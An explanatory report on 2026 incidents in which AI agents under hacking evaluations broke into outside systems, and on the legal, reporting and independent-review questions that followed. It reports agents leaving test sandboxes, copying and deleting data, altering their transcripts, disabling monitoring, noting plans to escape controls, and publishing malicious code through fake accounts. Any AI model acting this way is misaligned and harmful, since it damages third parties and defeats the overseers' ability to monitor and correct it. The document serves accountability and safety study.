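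So the shop, which had no part in the test, has the earliest and clearest deadline. It also has to explain its own security to a regulator. If the vendor had deleted the transcript and kept quiet, the shop would probably never have learned of the incident, and its deadline wouldn't have started to run. The rules do little to make whoever holds the evidence tell the party that has to report, so much depends on voluntary notice.

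The shop's duties depend on where its customers live. If all 640 lived in California, the shop would not have to notify them under that state's breach law. If the agent had also copied their passwords, the shop would have to notify them by 13 November and then send a copy of the notice to the attorney general. With 480 customers instead of 640, it would not have to send the copy.

### Tests, small harms and slow attribution

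The AI Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market, so a developer could argue that an incident with an unreleased model isn't reportable. That argument is weaker for the Hugging Face intrusion, because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product. The Act also exempts models that exist solely for scientific research, according to the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, but a company preparing a product could hardly claim that exemption.

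The Code counts its reporting deadline from when a developer learns that its model was involved, so slow attribution also delays the report. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face on 11 July, but OpenAI didn't connect the activity to its own testing until the weekend of 18 July, according to Lowenstein Sandler. A five-day deadline starting then would have fallen on 23 or 24 July, nearly two weeks after the breach.

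California's law doesn't exempt unreleased models. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has a channel for developers to submit summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The reporting threshold is the obstacle. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

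Arnold and Llerena had reached a more tentative version of that conclusion in July. Since the intrusion injured nobody, only the deception category could apply. It requires a model to use deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. They thought the models might have used such deception, but the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. Whether this happened outside such a test was also arguable, because ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking skill and not deception. They considered the increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet.

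Later evidence makes the first condition easier to satisfy. METR's report, which came out after the hearing, found that agents had altered some of their transcripts. In October OpenAI also reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That sounds much closer to the fourth category, though someone would still have to show the catastrophic risk. The public may not learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because California's SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests.

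One argument for a threshold this high is that an agency that received a report for every blocked connection would soon stop reading them. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. But the reports are short, so a lower threshold would add little work for developers. Arnold and Llerena also make the stronger point that a developer has to establish deception and catastrophic risk before it has to report, even though the report is meant to help the government find out about them. They would base the duty to report on how much the government could learn about risk from an incident. A developer could send a brief notice first and the details once it has dealt with the emergency.

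### When no human intended the access

A person who broke into Hugging Face as the agents did would very likely have committed a crime. The law is harder to apply to an agent because of the question of intent. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. No court has decided how this applies when an AI system breaks in without a person telling it to.

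Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), written by lawyers at an American firm, distinguishes three situations:

- A user tells the agent to break in. The agent is then a tool, and the user is responsible in the ordinary way.
- A user gives a capable agent a vague goal, and it breaks in to achieve it. A court might ask how foreseeable this was, and whether the user deliberately avoided finding out what the agent was doing.
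- The agent does something that its developer and operator neither intended nor expected. Criminal intent is then hard to prove, unless they had ignored warnings or switched off safeguards.

Irregular's tests look most like the last of these, since the people involved believed the machines were offline. OpenAI's position is weaker because, although it tried to isolate its agents, it had also removed safeguards, and its staff had seen an agent with unauthorised internet access in May and a network scan in June.

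Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company could be liable under the CFAA's recklessness provision if it runs a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside. The weakness in this theory is that recklessness applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The CFAA also defines "damage" narrowly, as impairment of data or systems. Copying the bicycle shop's records wouldn't qualify, but deleting a user account, as Claude Opus 4.7 did at one company, probably would.

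Schneier on Security asks how OpenAI's case differs from the Morris worm, and the same distinction helps answer that. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the internet and crashed many computers. He hadn't meant to crash them, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter them. OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the test environment. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that running the test amounted to intending the agents' access to outside systems, and none seems to have tried.

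It is also unsettled who "accesses" a computer when an agent does the work. On 4 August 2026 a federal appeals court considered Perplexity's AI shopping assistant, which used Amazon on customers' behalf. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought the customer, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon, because customers had directed the assistant and its traffic went through their own computers. An evaluation has no such customer, and the agent's traffic usually comes straight from the evaluator's or developer's servers. The court left open whether a company might be liable for an agent with more autonomy or a more direct connection, so evaluators have little reason to rely on the ruling.

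British law has a similar structure. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) identifies a possible gap where someone negligently or recklessly releases a system that later causes harm. Section 3 covers reckless damage, but only if the person knows their act is unauthorised. The article also warns that the next company will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen such an intrusion.

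Foreseeability matters more in civil cases. Legal experts quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* said claims would most likely rest on negligence, so a victim would have to show that the developer or tester failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Alston & Bird describe a recent California law under which defendants can't escape liability solely by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Lowenstein Sandler considers breach of contract perhaps the most immediate claim when an agent breaks a platform's rules, as AISI's did on GitHub.

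Small victims may also be unable to sue under the CFAA, because a civil claim generally requires at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The boat-hire company in the earlier example, with costs of $3,700, would have to rely on negligence or state law, and a lawyer could easily cost more than the claim is worth.

### Investigations and the California lawsuit

American states acted first. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI on 4 August to preserve its records of the breach, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office) describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model, but the model was still internal. The difference matters because some laws treat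 released and unreleased models differently.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and followed it with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. Duball adds in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that reports had surfaced the day before that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was investigating OpenAI and other developers.

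On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to Boone, the suit alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community, and made deceptive promises about safety. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

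These claims avoid the hardest question under the CFAA, which is whether anyone at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's systems, because they concern how the company developed its models and what it told the public. Bonta still has to prove that OpenAI's statements were misleading and that a danger arising inside a company's test can be a public nuisance. Boone mentions no request for compensation for Hugging Face.

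### Proposals to change the rules

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. SB 1047 listed a model acting on its own without a user's request, but only where this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so lawyers might have had much the same argument about it.

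Europe may instead loosen its rules on reporting data breaches. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed limiting reports to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours (Jones Day, 2025). The proposal would also create a single EU portal for reports under several laws, which would help companies that now have to work out which authority to contact. According to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, the proposal was still awaiting a committee decision in the European Parliament after amendments in July 2026. Under the proposed rule, the bicycle shop would have until Sunday to report, but it might not have to report at all, because only names and addresses were copied. The data protection authority would then have no record of the intrusion unless someone reported it voluntarily.

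The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs. Intent could then matter less, since a product can be defective even if nobody meant it to cause harm. The bill may not help people harmed during a test, because a developer could argue that an agent still under evaluation isn't yet a product. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

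## Publishing an account and letting outsiders check it

Reports to authorities often stay confidential, as they do under California's SB 53, so most people can judge an incident only from what the organisations involved choose to publish. Some readers distrust those accounts altogether. Pinsent Masons mentions commentators who wondered whether the summer's disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful new models. An organisation can also have commercial reasons to play down an incident.

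### What a report needs

To test either suspicion, readers need to find the following in the report:

- the number of runs the investigators searched, and how many others exist
- the search method, in enough detail to show what it could miss
- the dates on which the agent acted, somebody noticed, and the affected parties heard about it
- the effects on each party, with a label such as "company B" for anyone who wants to stay anonymous
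- whatever the investigators have not checked or can't find out
- later corrections, with dates and the original claim still visible

The table grades the four organisations' public accounts up to early December 2026. OpenAI's column includes METR's report on the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI invited the investigators and its own report came out the same day, 26 August.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI | Irregular |
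|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs searched | Partial: about 1,300 transcripts, from "tens of thousands" of agents | Full: 141,006 runs, then about 481 million transcripts | Full: all 122 | Partial: a rate, but no number of runs |
| Search method | Partial: how OpenAI selected transcripts for METR | Full: both searches, and what the first one missed | Partial: automated scans and expert reading | None |
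| When it happened | Full: mainly 8 to 13 July | Partial: months, such as January for the fourth incident | Full: 25 to 28 July | None |
| When somebody noticed | Full: 19 and 20 July | Full: 23 and 24 July; August for the fourth | Full: 28 July | None |
| When those affected heard | Partial: 20 July for Hugging Face | Partial: from 27 July; no date for the fourth | Partial: before 4 August | None |
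| Effects on each party | Partial: mostly Hugging Face | Partial: the fourth only in outline | Partial: grouped by type of behaviour | Partial: one unnamed victim |
| What remains unknown | Full, mainly in METR's report | Full | Full | Partial: an audit is still going on |
| Corrections | Partial: a fuller report in August | Full: September | Partial: a follow-up in October | None so far |

Irregular waited until its customers had commented in public, and left most of the details to them. Its rate of fewer than one incident in 10,000 simulations could mean up to nine incidents in 100,000 runs or up to 99 in a million. Readers can't tell which is closer to the real count without the number of runs, which Irregular could publish without naming a customer. Outsiders also can't check its claim that all the later disclosures concern one underlying issue without dates and labels for the victims.

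Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's 37-page report omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. OpenAI didn't respond to her question about it. METR reports that the instructions required agents to solve each task in one specified way. Without the prompt itself, readers can't judge how clearly OpenAI told the agents which systems to leave alone.

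### Six days inside OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate how its agents had behaved. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice in August, so they worked there for six days in total.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A search like that misses agents that used the shared message board for other purposes. After the investigators raised the problem, OpenAI searched for every run that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. METR says it significantly revised its report after each return visit, which suggests that two days would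 have been too short.

The investigators also checked how complete their data was. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the run that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but because many transcripts had small gaps, the data covered a little over 90% of it. Other investigators can use the same check whenever they have two separate records of the same events.

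The outside reviewers spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data. They also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, or about $67,000 for each day on site.

### What those six days left open

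OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions, all about the agents and the test. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, the quality of its own investigation and the extent of the security damage. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't try to confirm its claims. So readers can't learn from METR's report whether OpenAI should have acted on the warnings its staff saw in May and June.

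The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One of these agents missed a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to accept the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive.

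Sol was one of the models in the incident, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied in its analysis. A second model from another developer could have reanalysed a sample. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor, but it could run an open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did during its investigation.

OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could describe the terms of the work and tell readers whether important information was missing. It reports that nothing important is missing except where noted. OpenAI allowed the report to quote 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning. METR's private version had more than 100, so the public one paraphrases some of them. METR also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI.

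METR admits in a footnote that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It stands by its conclusions. The admission is honest, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. A developer could reduce this pressure by promising access to the next investigation before anyone has seen the results of the current one.

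### How Anthropic corrected itself

On 30 July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which an open internet connection had led Claude to mistake real targets for parts of the simulation. On 31 August it also pointed to two faults in the models themselves, which it called motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task, but its investigation was still preliminary.

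Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published later, on 9 September, gave a firmer diagnosis. It concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning by interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they were doing. It also concluded that they had been reckless, because they kept trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm.

The July account relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, partly because, Anthropic says, it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Its later experiments show how easily those statements change. When Anthropic paused replays of the Mythos 5 run and asked about real-world harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers. This rose to 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. When the model admitted some risk and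 Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7% of the time.

This is a good correction because it repeats the old claim, explains what was wrong with it and makes the company's own product look worse. But wanting to disclose quickly only partly excuses the old claim, since Anthropic could have published the facts in July without settling on a cause.

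The September account has its own weaknesses. Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify the results and couldn't check all of their work by hand. It found no single cause in the models' training and had not yet studied the fourth incident in the same depth. It still trusts the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

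Drawing on their own incident, Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. Under that rule, Anthropic would have investigated the models' conduct in July as well as the connection.

### What the later reviews have reported

By September METR had agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents. The agreement covers transcripts from before and after the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. It initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended on 4 November. As of early December, METR does not seem to have published any findings about the incidents.

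AISI announced on 4 August that it planned to have METR review its incident and that the two were still working out the scope. That review doesn't seem to be public either.

AISI and Anthropic each published a further study of AISI's incident on 23 October. AISI (2026) examined why Mythos 5 attacked the open-source project, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both studies found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested. But they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were aware of being evaluated. Readers of only one study could easily have missed this disagreement, so it helped that the two organisations worked separately. Still, neither is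 disinterested, since Anthropic trained the model and AISI ran the test.

### Assessors who stay

In an investigation like the one at OpenAI, outsiders get access only after the company has found an incident and decided to invite them. With standing access, they could look for incidents themselves.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help attackers or competitors, but evaluators can examine that information and publish their conclusions. It wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money or operations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members work in Anthropic's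 offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require some redactions.

OpenAI's November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, covers four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

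METR's work in the second half of 2026 shows how much the terms can vary.

| | Hugging Face intrusion | Anthropic's risk report | Speed of AI research at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 26 August | 20 October | 5 November |
| What METR could use | Transcripts, messages and interviews | One internal report | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Time | Six days on site | A "relatively lightweight" review | Eleven weeks |
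| The developer's rights | Redaction | Veto and redaction | Redaction |
| What the developer removed | Some details, including how it had trained the main model | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under older terms and expect different ones in future. Anthropic could have blocked the review but removed nothing from it. It removed much more material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to protect information that could help other developers. This is probably because the reviewers had more access and so saw more secrets that had to be left out. METR did secure the right to tell readers about redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it lists the important evidence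 it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where they have to trust its judgement.

Staffing is another constraint. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort on the November report at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. That is roughly 138 working days, more than seven times the 18 that three people spent at OpenAI. Six people can't read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so they should at least be able to run their own searches and choose which transcripts to examine.

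SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the comparison is weak because bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't remove them.

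Even an assessor without legal powers can notice an incident that the company has overlooked or played down. Developers can withdraw an assessor's access, and this seems to be a bigger threat to its independence than a lack of money. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need developers' fees. A regulator could make assessors more independent by legally requiring developers to provide access and choosing which assessors receive it.

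### Releasing a transcript

Anthropic went further than the other three organisations by publishing the transcript of the Mythos 5 run that uploaded a harmful package to PyPI. Outsiders can use it to test their own monitors or to check whether Anthropic misread any of the evidence. The transcript covers only one of the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents. However, that run's misalignment worries Anthropic most, so the company does not seem to have chosen it to look good.

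Someone could learn from a published account how to attack others. An evaluator can reduce this risk by removing working code, passwords and details of any unfixed flaw, and can mark each gap so that readers know something is missing. In this case the release seems justified because the package had been off PyPI for a long time and registries already screen for harmful software.

The same choice would be much harder to defend for the run in which Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data. That transcript could contain email addresses and private chats, and even without them, the description of the website might identify the company. Removing names may not keep people anonymous, since Reuters found Demir even though AISI's report didn't name him.

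For runs like these, the evaluator should let an outside assessor read the original transcripts, show each victim the part about its own systems, and publish a summary. It can also publish a hash of the originals. A copy given to an assessor could leak. METR has disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026, although it believes that nobody reached sensitive information. Having assessors read the transcripts on the evaluator's machines is safer.

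### What incident databases add

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. It classifies incidents by the type of harm, the industry and the people affected, and links to news articles. Researchers can therefore compare incidents at different companies without finding each company's announcement. An entry can also remain available after a company edits or takes down its own web page.

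The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* is a limited account. An AI model wrote the summary and the classification, and the OECD warns readers not to report the information as its official view. The entry lists harm to property and reputation, and names businesses as the affected group. It gives the AI system's task as detecting events or anomalies, although the models were trying to break into computers. It doesn't give the number of runs. The stored version mentions only three organisations and incidents between April and July, so it leaves out the January incident that Anthropic disclosed in September.

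The number of entries in an incident database can be misleading. News reports about Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic may describe the same faulty test at Irregular, which a database could record as one incident or three. It would help to give the shared cause one identifier and each affected party its own, and to keep a dated list of corrections.

A database built from news articles also misses incidents that nobody has made public. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. METR had already documented dozens of further cases across the major developers in its risk report. If companies kept these logs in a common format, an outside assessor could compare them with the public database and report how many incidents were missing from it, even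 if the details had to stay confidential.
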